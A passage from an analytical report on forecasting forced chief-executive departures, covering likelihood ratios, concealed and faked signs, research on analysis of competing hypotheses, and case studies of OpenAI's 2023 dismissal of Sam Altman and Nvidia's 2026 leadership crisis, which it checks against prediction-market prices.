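Suppose outsiders learn of only one in three hirings of a new law firm. They would then see this sign before 20% of dismissals and in 5% of other periods. The likelihood ratio for seeing no such news is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84, so its absence lowers the odds of a dismissal by only about 16%. If every hiring became public, the ratio would be 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, and seeing no news would lower the odds by more than half.

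Analysts should not multiply these small reductions together, because the indicators may all be missing for the same reason. A board that keeps its lawyers secret will probably keep its meetings and candidates secret too. If ten indicators each had a ratio of 0.84 and none appeared, multiplying the ratios would wrongly cut the odds by more than 80%. Analysts should also record "checked and found nothing" separately from "not checked", because only the first is evidence.

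A sudden quiet can be a sign of a change in leadership or control. Pherson Associates list fewer emergency calls about gangs among the signs that one gang has come to dominate an area, since the fighting stops when one gang wins. If directors who have criticised a chief executive in public for a year suddenly stop, they may have made peace with him or agreed to remove him.

### Signs that people can hide or fake

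Pherson Associates warn that targets learn an analyst's indicators and adapt. Suppose boards realise that reporters watch for new law firms, and most of those planning a dismissal start using the company's usual firm. If only 20% of them now hire a new firm, compared with 15% of other boards, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.3, and an indicator that was once good barely helps the analyst tell the two groups apart. Once she publishes a list, the signs that are easiest to avoid are likely to lose value first.

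Fakery changes the other half of the ratio by making the sign more common when no dismissal is coming. The chief executive's allies might invent a plot to rally shareholders behind him, or a rival might spread a rumour to unsettle his customers. Suppose false reports of a new law firm appear in 2% of the periods when the company has not hired one. An outsider would then see a report before 20.8% of dismissals and in 6.7% of other periods. The ratio falls from 4 to 3.1, so even a few false reports lower it noticeably when true ones are rare.

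Heuer and Pherson suggest adding deception to the list of competing explanations where it is a real possibility. If a board declares full confidence in its chief executive, an analyst would compare three explanations: the directors mean it, they are hiding a plan to replace the chief executive, or they are undecided and want to calm the markets. The statement fits all three, so it should barely lower her estimate of the chance that the chief executive will be replaced. It might even raise that estimate, because boards have little reason to declare confidence in a leader whom nobody has questioned.

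The Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to consider deception while they examine a report's source and content, and complains that they too often leave it for a separate review. While examining the report, they can ask who could have planted it and what that person would gain. Acts that require a sacrifice deserve more weight, as do signs recorded by someone outside the conspiracy. For example, an investor can deny wanting control, but many countries require him to disclose a large shareholding.

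### Signs that appear too late

Some signs become visible only after the event. Starbucks's filing about Laxman Narasimhan, for example, helps a researcher classify his exit, but it came a day after the announcement, too late to help anyone foresee it. The analyst should therefore record when each indication happened, for the chronology, and when an outsider could first have known about it, to judge whether it could have given warning.

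If an analyst ignores the date on which outsiders learned each fact, past cases will make her indicators look much better than they are. After a dismissal, reporters and courts investigate what the directors did, and they may establish that 60% of the boards had hired a new law firm. Nobody investigates the boards that dismissed no one, so for those she has only press reports, which may show that 5% had hired one. Dividing 60% by 5% gives a ratio of 12. The correct comparison uses what outsiders knew at the time for both groups. If they knew of a new law firm at 20% of the boards that went on to dismiss someone, the ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4.

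### Events with no earlier example

Counting past cases does not work if the event has never happened in a comparable organisation, or has happened only once. Suppose an analyst finds that a sign preceded the one known dismissal and appeared in none of 30 quiet periods. Dividing the sign's frequency before dismissals by its frequency in quiet periods gives an infinite ratio. But if the sign's true rate in quiet periods were 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding it in none of the 30. A single dismissal is also very little evidence of how often the sign comes first, so the analyst cannot even be confident that the true ratio is above 1.

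When an organisation has never changed hands, an analyst has to rely on analogies with other organisations and on what a change would require. Heuer and Pherson describe an exercise called What If? analysis, in which analysts imagine that the event has already happened and explain how it came about. The exercise can produce indicators without a precedent, because even a first dismissal needs a valid vote and someone to take over.

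The CIA training aid assumes that clear and timely reports before such surprises will remain the exception. It recommends looking for precedents that resemble the present case in important respects, and listening for signs that people are losing patience with the status quo. Its author reviewed more than two dozen cases of surprise between 1939 and 2010. These cases are a good source of ideas, but an analyst cannot use them to calculate likelihood ratios because they don't show how often leaders sounded impatient and then did nothing.

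The training aid also gives weight to anomalies, meaning facts that do not fit the accepted picture. Grabo agrees, writing that many anomalies lead nowhere but "all crises are made up of anomalies". She also insists that ticking items off a list has never produced a warning. An analyst who watches only the items on her list may miss an odd fact that nobody thought to include. If she adds a sign after seeing it, she should give it a modest ratio, because someone looking for suspicious events at a large company could find one in almost any week.

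### What the experiments show

Most research on structured techniques concerns Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which uses the same kind of table as the Indicators Validator. The analyst lists mutually exclusive explanations and marks each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. She then scores each explanation only by the evidence against it and favours the one with the least. Heuer designed this to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. ACH has no step for considering base rates.

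Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive half a day's training in ACH and told them to use it. The others could work as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had twelve facts about him, such as his language, and knew how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation above, he most probably belonged to the 30% tribe. The evidence raised its probability to 46% and lowered the largest tribe's to 31%.

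| What the analysts did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far their conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

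The smaller totals leave out people whose written work did not allow a judgement. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts think harder about which facts were informative, but it did not help them find the answer. Neither group scored much above the 25% expected from guessing. The most worrying result for warning work is that the ACH group neglected the population shares, because base rates in warning are usually low and an analyst who ignores them will raise far too many alarms.

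The ACH group also had to name future indicators that would support or undermine their conclusions. Eighteen of the analysts produced 68 indicators. Dhami and colleagues judged that 22 would confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 would count against it and 27 could do either. About 40% of the indicators were therefore ambiguous, even though the analysts had been trained in a method built on ruling out explanations.

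Other studies have been no more favourable to ACH. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. Those who used ACH were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Whitesmith (2019) found that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, replaced the perfectly accurate evidence of earlier tests with reports of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, examined whether the way ACH lays out information helps to reduce bias. Critics add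 that analysts who rate evidence one item at a time may overlook the connections between items, and so count the three signs of one quarrel three times.

Together, the experiments suggest that ACH as a whole brings little or no benefit and may do some harm, although parts of it may be useful. There is less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of papers, because two report the same experiment and Mandel is an author of three. The samples are also small. One earlier test, described by Dhami and colleagues, involved only 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without experience of analysis but not in those with it.

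Defenders of ACH can reply that the British analysts hardly used it, since only 5 of the 25 based their choice solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the technique requires. Heuer and Pherson compare ACH to a flu shot, which can prevent the illness but not cure it, so they would not expect it to help an analyst who has already made up her mind. They also claim other benefits, such as a record of the reasoning that colleagues can check and a calmer way to handle disagreements.

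A preliminary review by the research organisation RAND offers some support for structured techniques. In a limited sample of American intelligence reports, the minority that used them covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But analysts who had more time may have been more likely both to use a technique and to cover more outcomes, and covering more outcomes does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

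Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a neat puzzle, it is unlikely to help with a messy one. That does not quite follow, because they gave their analysts all four explanations at the start, and nearly everyone considered all four. In real work the correct explanation may be one that nobody has thought of, and a technique that makes people list alternatives might help there even if it does not improve the scoring. Poor compliance may weaken the study's evidence against ACH, but it also counts against the method, because analysts who do not follow it after half a day's training may not follow it in a busy week either.

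These experiments tested ACH, not the Indicators Validator, and none concerned a change of control. They give analysts good reason to keep ACH's list of alternatives but not its scoring. A British defence intelligence handbook has already partly changed the scoring. Its version of ACH tells analysts to judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, as the likelihood ratio requires, and then to convert those judgements into points and add them up. Adding points still leaves out the base rate, and it counts three reports of the same quarrel three times.

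## Testing the method on OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. The case is a good test because a few directors prepared the dismissal in secret, and three of them have since described the preparations under oath. An analyst can compare what the directors knew the day before the dismissal with what was public at the time.

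Most of the testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The other main source is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board commissioned after Altman's return. Neither source is neutral. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and its new directors had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The three directors who testified had all lost their seats. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

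### Who held the votes

In November 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Three of its six members were OpenAI executives: Altman, chief scientist Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The three independent directors, who held no shares, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

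If dismissing Altman took a majority of the six sitting directors, it needed four votes. Altman and Brockman would not vote for it, so the other four all had to agree. An outside analyst would probably have judged Sutskever the most reluctant of the four, because he had founded the company with Altman and Brockman and worked under Altman. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

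She would have picked the wrong man. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time it was not feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The remaining directors then disagreed for months about who should fill the vacancies, according to a press report in a bibliography by the writer Gwern. So Sutskever had the intent long before he had the votes, and departures he had done nothing to cause gave him the chance to act.

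### How four directors prepared the dismissal

Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was also complaining. *How Did a CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (China Entrepreneur, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who drew on interviews with about 260 people. In Hao's account, Murati told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026).

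The directors considered milder remedies. Toner suggested giving Altman specific goals and reviewing his performance after 12 months. Sutskever replied that Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would remain. They also discussed taking Brockman off the board.

In October a quarrel about a research paper made matters worse. Toner had co-written a paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had increased competitive pressure in the industry, and contrasting this with the caution of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which had held back its own chatbot. Altman thought such criticism did more harm when it came from a director. According to Hao, Altman told Sutskever that Toner should leave the board and that another director agreed. Sutskever asked that director, who denied having said so. Sutskever himself testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously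 inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported Toner's removal.

The quarrel may also have given the directors a reason to hurry. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November, Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint loyal directors. Altman and Brockman would actually still have needed one ally for a majority on a board of five, but that was one fewer than on a board of six, so it would have been much easier for Altman to control the appointments. However, Gwern was inferring this from outside, and WilmerHale's summary attributes the decision to lost trust without mentioning future appointments.

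One or more of the three independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to all three as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the people she mentioned. Since Murati had also complained to Toner directly, the directors may have heard some of the same grievances through two channels and taken the repetition as confirmation. Whether the complaints were accurate matters less to an analyst judging intent than it would to a court, because the directors acted on what they believed.

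They also kept the decision from Brockman, their own chairman, and from Microsoft. On the evening of 16 November they told Murati by video and asked her to serve as interim chief executive, and she accepted. A photograph published with O'Brien (2023) shows Altman at a business summit in San Francisco that day. According to Brockman, Sutskever messaged Altman that night asking to talk at noon on Friday.

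### The dismissal and the return

Altman joined the call from a hotel in Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) said he was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, someone asked whether a particular event had led to the decision, and Sutskever said he could not give details.

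*OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that by Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board instead replaced her with Shear. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI, though he did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, recalled that the other directors were more favourable, and said it failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

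On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman. A majority of OpenAI's employees signed an open letter threatening to resign, according to the timeline on *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, a page on the play-money prediction site Manifold. Hao reports that Murati signed first and that Sutskever also signed. On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

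Whether Altman's dismissal counts as a change of control depends on the wording of the question. The board reversed itself after four days, so the dismissal fails the seven-day test borrowed from the study of coups. It would pass if measured to the official reinstatement, which Fortune (2023) dates to 29 November, twelve days after the dismissal. The change in the board was lasting either way, since only one of the six directors kept his seat throughout. A regulator relying on those directors to supervise Altman would have had to count that as a change of control.

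### What the participants say about the reasons

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. She said in an interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

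Altman says there were "misunderstandings". He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WilmerHale's findings support part of each account. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that the board had described its reasons accurately in its statement and had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

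WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony that the directors doubted their oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Both can be right if the directors had no particular unsafe product in mind and acted because they could not rely on Altman's word.

The participants agree that trust had broken down, which is the most important point for warning purposes. Nobody points to a single event that forced the decision, so an outsider had no published date to watch, unlike the CIA in 1991, which had the date of the Soviet treaty signing.

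### Sorting the signs by who could see them

The table below sorts the evidence into three columns to guard against hindsight. The first lists what anyone could have found by 16 November. The second lists what somebody inside the company or on its board already knew and could have told an analyst. The third lists what no source could have reported, because it had not happened yet or nobody had established it.

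| Subject | Public beforehand | Known only to insiders | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Six directors, with vacancies unfilled | Sutskever wanted Altman out and thought a majority was possible | Sutskever would change sides within days |
| Relations with Altman | Toner's paper | The quarrel over her seat, and the complaints of Murati and Sutskever | WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down |
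| Preparations | None | The screenshots, the memo and Murati's acceptance | The decision would last four days |
| Staff | Senior researchers had left to found Anthropic | Some of them had complained to the board about Altman first | Most employees would threaten to resign |
| Microsoft | It supplied money and computing power | The directors had not consulted it | It would offer jobs to Altman and his staff |

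Nearly everything that pointed to a dismissal is in the second column. Some of it came out quickly, and commentators were discussing the quarrel over Toner's seat by 22 November, but Sutskever did not testify about the memo until almost two years later. Someone reading the whole story now can easily forget that an outside analyst would have had only the first column.

The lack of public preparations was not evidence against a dismissal here, because the four directors already had the votes. They needed only a memo, some private calls and an interim leader from inside the company.

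### How often the public signs lead nowhere

No one has counted how often each of these signs appears at similar companies where the chief executive stays, so any likelihood ratio for them is a judgement. OpenAI's own history does offer some comparisons.

The nonprofit board had controlled the company since before Microsoft's first investment in 2019, so it had the same power to dismiss Altman in the quiet months as in November 2023. That power was an indicator of capability but not of intent. The departure of Anthropic's founders at the end of 2020 was a stronger sign of discontent, but almost three years passed without a dismissal, so by 2023 the ratio for this indicator was close to 1.

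Unfilled board seats are common because directors leave for other jobs or over conflicts of interest, and finding successors can take months. The vacancies at OpenAI mattered because of who remained, and an outsider who knew about the vacancies could not tell which of the remaining directors had stopped trusting Altman. If vacancies are somewhat more common before a dismissal than at other times, a ratio of 1.5 seems generous.

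Toner's paper is the most interesting public sign, because directors rarely criticise their own company in print. But it fits Toner's own departure from the board at least as well, and Altman did seek that departure. The paper also praised parts of OpenAI's safety work, and Gwern described the critical passage as an inoffensive page in a paper that no one read. An analyst who happened to notice the paper could reasonably give it a ratio of 2.5.

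Other events look meaningful only because of what followed. On 14 November, three days before the dismissal, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid version of ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO, Saying New Leadership Needed* mentions the pause, but also gives an ordinary explanation, that demand was straining the system. Rapid growth is not usually a sign that a company is about to fire its chief executive, so nobody would have put a pause in subscriptions on a list of indicators drawn up in advance.

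Altman's appearance at the summit should not have reassured an observer, because a leader's confident behaviour is evidence of stability only if he would know of a plot, and Altman did not know of this one. The planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion according to *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), would also have suggested stability, but it turned out to matter more for the reversal of his dismissal.

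### What an outsider could fairly have said on 16 November

Suppose an analyst had started from a 3.5% yearly chance of a forced departure, the middle of the range suggested earlier for a single figure. That is about 1.8% over six months. Multiplying the ratios for the vacancies and the paper gives 3.75, which would raise her estimate to about 6%. Both signs might reflect the same divided board, so 6% is an upper limit, and a fair range would have been 2% to 6%.

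She could have been much more confident about capability. Four directors could dismiss Altman whenever they liked, three of them had no money at stake, and the largest investor had no vote. She might have told a customer that if these directors ever turned against him, there would probably be no warning.

The analyst could not have said anything useful about timing. A 6% risk spread evenly over six months is about 0.03% per day, and she had no reason to think a dismissal more likely on 17 November than on the days around it. Anyone who predicted on the Thursday that Altman would be gone by the weekend would have been guessing or relying on a source inside the company.

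At the prices used earlier, a customer needed a probability above 12.5% to justify paying for a second supplier, and the public evidence supported a probability far below that. On a strict test, the method would therefore not have warned of Altman's dismissal. That would have been the right result, because an analyst who issued a warning on evidence this weak would also have issued warnings about many companies where nothing happened.

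Forecasters did not anticipate the dismissal either. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) discusses a Manifold market on Altman's position that had been open since September. The market's price held steady through the autumn and collapsed on the day of the dismissal. The post's text describes the shape of the curve but gives no figure for 16 November, so the market is better evidence of when forecasters changed their estimates than of how likely they had thought a dismissal was. If anyone with inside knowledge had bet on a dismissal before that day, they had not moved the price.

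The other platforms opened their questions too late to forecast Altman's dismissal. Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, created contracts on his future after he had gone. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) opened on 18 November, and Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) on 20 November. The Manifold page whose timeline records the staff letter has a different weakness. Its question is whether Altman will be chief executive at the end of 2024, and a departure followed by a return counts as a yes. A trader who foresaw the dismissal and bet against Altman would have lost by holding the bet until the question resolved.

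### What an insider could have said

Whether an inside source would have helped depends on who the source was. Brockman chaired the board but didn't know about the plan to dismiss Altman, so he could honestly have told an analyst that Altman's job was safe. Most employees would have said the same.

Someone who had read Sutskever's memo was in a very different position. Sutskever took a risk in writing it, because its discovery would probably have ended his working relationship with Altman. The independent directors had asked for the evidence, which suggests that they were weighing a decision and not just listening to a colleague. Sutskever and the three independent directors also made up the only possible majority for removing Altman.

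Suppose directors ask for such a file before half of all dismissals and in one in 100 other periods. The likelihood ratio is then 50, which raises the six-month probability from 1.8% to about 48%. The reader's knowledge of the votes would justify a higher estimate, but the company's history would be a reason for caution. In 2020 several people, including Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei, had separately expressed doubts about Altman to the board, and it was they who left. An estimate of 50% to 75% would have been defensible and high enough for a strategic warning.

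But the memo gave no date. Its reader might have expected the directors to act or give up within weeks or a few months, because the risk of a leak grew each week and Altman was trying to remove one of them. Sutskever later called the process rushed, and WilmerHale found that the board had acted "on an abridged timeframe", so even the participants may not have known the date long in advance.

Murati was probably better placed to foresee the dismissal than anyone else outside the four directors who decided on it. She had supplied much of the evidence and had talked with Sutskever about removing Altman. In Hao's account, she learned of the decision on the evening of 16 November, less than a day before the announcement. She could therefore have given a strategic warning well in advance, but a tactical one only overnight. Altman's own tactical warning was a message asking for a conversation, which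 a colleague might send for many reasons.

### Who could undo the dismissal

The return needs its own analysis because different people had the power to bring it about. Sutskever's change of heart did not cost the board its legal majority. After Altman and Brockman had gone it had four members, and the three independent directors could in principle have carried on without him. What they lacked was a company willing to work for the leader they chose. To judge whether a dismissal will last, an analyst should therefore list the people whose cooperation the new leadership cannot do without, and ask what each could withhold:

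- Labour. OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people who could find other jobs. Most had contracts that included equity, and many hoped to sell shares soon, so a collapse would have cost them money. Microsoft's readiness to hire them made the threat to leave believable.
- Money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Other investors pressed for Altman's return, using Microsoft and key staff as leverage, and considered suing the board, according to press headlines in a second bibliography by Gwern. The independent directors had no shares to lose, but the company they were responsible for still needed funds.
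- Computing power. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines, and could not quickly have replaced them.

How far Microsoft used its position is disputed. Microsoft first said that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). Musk's lawyer called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, instrumental in Altman's reinstatement. Nadella denied demanding it and said that Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while making contingency plans to hire Altman and his staff, ABC7 Bay Area reported. In Altman and Taylor's messages to employees, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us", which confirms at least the offer. None of these accounts describes a threat to cut off computing power. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, because hiring the staff would have had much the same effect.

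WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect dismissing Altman to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". According to Hao, the directors believed that Murati already handled much of the daily work and that OpenAI's reputation would attract a good successor.

The aftermath of the vote resembles the coordination problem that Naunihal Singh found in coups, because each employee had to guess whether colleagues would stay or leave. The board gave employees no explanation that might have persuaded them the matter was settled, while Altman's supporters gave them a letter on which everyone could see the signatures accumulate. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The case fits the analogy closely, but one case can't establish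 that boardroom disputes generally work this way.

The participants disagree about how the directors responded to the pressure. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission. He recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI, and she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). If Sutskever remembers correctly, the threat to resign influenced at least one director less than the staff assumed, although the board still gave in.

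Most of this leverage was public before 17 November, including the employees' equity and Microsoft's supply of computers. An analyst could therefore have said more about whether a dismissal would last than about whether it would happen. Suppose she had put the chance of a dismissal within six months at 6%, and the chance that staff and Microsoft would then reverse it at 40%. The chance of a lasting dismissal would have been 0.06 × 0.6, or 3.6%. The 40% is invented, but with even a rough figure, a customer would have known that an announced dismissal might be reversed.

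Indications of a reversal also became public as they happened. Senior people resigned on Friday, the interim chief executive was working to bring her predecessor back by Sunday, and most of the staff had signed the letter on Monday. But Shear's appointment suggested that the board was standing firm, and Microsoft's job offer could be read as proof that Altman had moved on, although it also strengthened the staff's bargaining position.

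Traders were slow to see which reading was right. On 20 November, Polymarket traders put the chance that Altman would be back by the end of the year at 10%, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported a 55% chance a day later. The odds rose elevenfold, but only on the day the board gave in.

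## Checking the estimate against prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract on a chief executive's departure by the end of the year costs 16 cents, traders are in effect putting the chance at about 16%. An analyst can check her estimate against that price for free. The price may reflect facts she has missed, since anyone who knows more than the other traders can profit by trading.

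Traders read the same news as the analyst. If she raises her estimate because a board has opened an inquiry, and raises it again because the market price jumped on the same announcement, she counts the inquiry twice. She does better to work out her own estimate before checking the price, and then look for whatever explains the difference between them.

Most of the contracts on Sam Altman opened only after OpenAI dismissed him. The Nvidia case is a fuller test. In November 2026, traders could bet on the exit of the dominant AI chipmaker's chief executive before it happened, and then on his return.

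### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had led it ever since. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future as leadership crisis deepens* (2026), he owned only about 3.6% of the shares, and a majority of the 11 directors could remove him with or without cause. Nvidia's board, like OpenAI's, already had the capability to remove its chief executive.

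On Sunday 8 November Huang admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. News organisations had reported that US intelligence officials suspected the woman, a former executive at a large Nvidia customer, of links to a Chinese spy agency. NPR had not confirmed such reports (*Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026), and China denies the espionage allegations. Also on 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an independent inquiry into whether foreign intelligence had targeted Huang, and said it had confidence in his leadership.

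On 10 November the independent directors confirmed that they had hired outside lawyers for the inquiry, according to People Matters' *Nvidia's boardroom may be preparing its biggest reboot yet*. The New York Times then reported that Huang had had a relationship with an executive who worked under him. On 11 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove him, and Bloomberg reported that it had been working with an outside firm to identify replacements. The directors met that evening. The next day Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would be interim chief executive. Harvey Jones became chair.

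On 17 November both Jones and Kress said publicly that the board would not bring Huang back. On 22 November the directors voted to bring him back, according to Observer, and Nvidia announced the unanimous decision the next morning.

The table lists market prices beside these dates. The prices for Jensen Huang's exit come from Grigera Naón's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (2026), International Business Times' *Kalshi Traders Give Jensen Huang 33% Chance of Leaving Nvidia CEO Role* and The Korea Times. The prices for his return come from The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s next CEO*, International Business Times' *Rene Haas Leads Kalshi Odds to Become Next Nvidia CEO* and Grigera Naón's *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (2026).

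| Date | What had happened | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Admission and inquiry the day before | Exit by year-end | Polymarket 16%, Kalshi 17–18% |
| 9 November | The same | Exit by end of March | Polymarket 22% |
| 11 November | Press reports that the board may remove him | Exit by year-end | Polymarket 88% |
| 13 November | Resignation the day before | Huang is next chief executive | Kalshi 15%, then about 7% |
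| 16 November | Public campaign for his return | Huang is next chief executive | Kalshi 17% |
| 22 November, evening | Board votes, unannounced | Huang is next chief executive | Polymarket 11% |
| 23 November | Return announced | Huang is next chief executive | Polymarket 97% |

### What the prices of 9 November implied

On 9 November, three days before Huang's exit, 52 days of the year remained. At a constant hazard, a 16% chance of an exit over those 52 days implies a total hazard of −ln(0.84), or 0.174, which is about 0.0034 a day. The chance of an exit within three days was therefore about 1%.

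The second Polymarket price shows how traders spread the risk over time. A 22% chance by the end of March means a total hazard of 0.248. Subtracting 0.174 leaves 0.074 for the 90 days after New Year, or about 0.0008 a day, a quarter of the earlier rate. Traders evidently thought that if Huang lasted through the first weeks, he would probably stay. They may well have thought the risk was highest in the first few days, in which case 1% is too low. If half of the risk before New Year fell in the first ten days, the chance for those three days was about 2.6%.

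Even so, 16% by year-end was far above the base rate. A forced-departure rate of 3% a year gives about 0.4% over 52 days. Moving from 0.4% to 16% multiplies the odds by about 44, so traders were treating the admission and the inquiry as very strong evidence. An analyst who had given the two a joint likelihood ratio of 5 would have reached only 2%, and the market price should have made her ask whether she had underrated the evidence.

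The price also implied a chance of removal above 12.5%, the level above which a second supplier was worth its cost in the earlier example. A customer with the same costs should therefore have started looking for one on 9 November, even though Grigera Naón's headline that day correctly described Huang as likely to keep his job.

Polymarket gave no earlier warning of the dismissal than the newspapers did. Its price reached 88% only after the press had reported the board's plans. Globes' *בפולימרקט מתמחרים*, an Israeli report from the morning of 12 November, gives the odds of an announcement as 63% by that day, 79% by the end of the month and 84% by the end of the year. Traders were more confident that he would leave than they were about the date. Observer reported that the directors had accepted his resignation on the 11th, so they may already have made the decision while traders were still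 guessing the date.

### Why one case cannot show that a market is badly calibrated

A market is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its prices imply. Roughly one in six of the events it prices at 16% should happen, and Huang's exit could have been one that did.

Suppose a rival forecaster had put the probability of his exit by year-end at 50%, compared with the market's 16%. He did leave, and she had given that outcome about three times the probability that the market had (0.50 / 0.16), which is modest evidence that she was the better judge. If he had stayed, the evidence would have favoured the market by a ratio of about 1.7 (0.84 / 0.50). Neither result would be enough to establish which of them to trust next time.

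His return, which the market had priced at 11%, was a second surprise. On the market's own prices, the chance of both was about 0.16 × 0.11, or just under 2%. Anyone who judges markets by cases like this one that made the news will underrate them, because platforms list a great many contracts and journalists write about the ones that end in a surprise.

A fair test would cover every contract on a chief executive's departure, including those on people who stayed, and record each price at a fixed time before the deadline. No published study seems to have done this. With 100 unrelated contracts priced at 16%, the observed share of exits would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The test could distinguish a true rate of 16% from one of 30%, but not from one of 20%. Several contracts on the same person would provide little more evidence than one. Because platforms often open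 such contracts after a scandal, the results might not apply to chief executives whom nobody has questioned.

Prediction markets' record on elections is a poor guide to how well they predict a secret board vote, which has no fixed date, published polls or heavy trading. Grigera Naón reports that Kalshi and Polymarket called most congressional races correctly in November 2026, though they missed some upsets.

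### Thin trading, distant dates and contract wording

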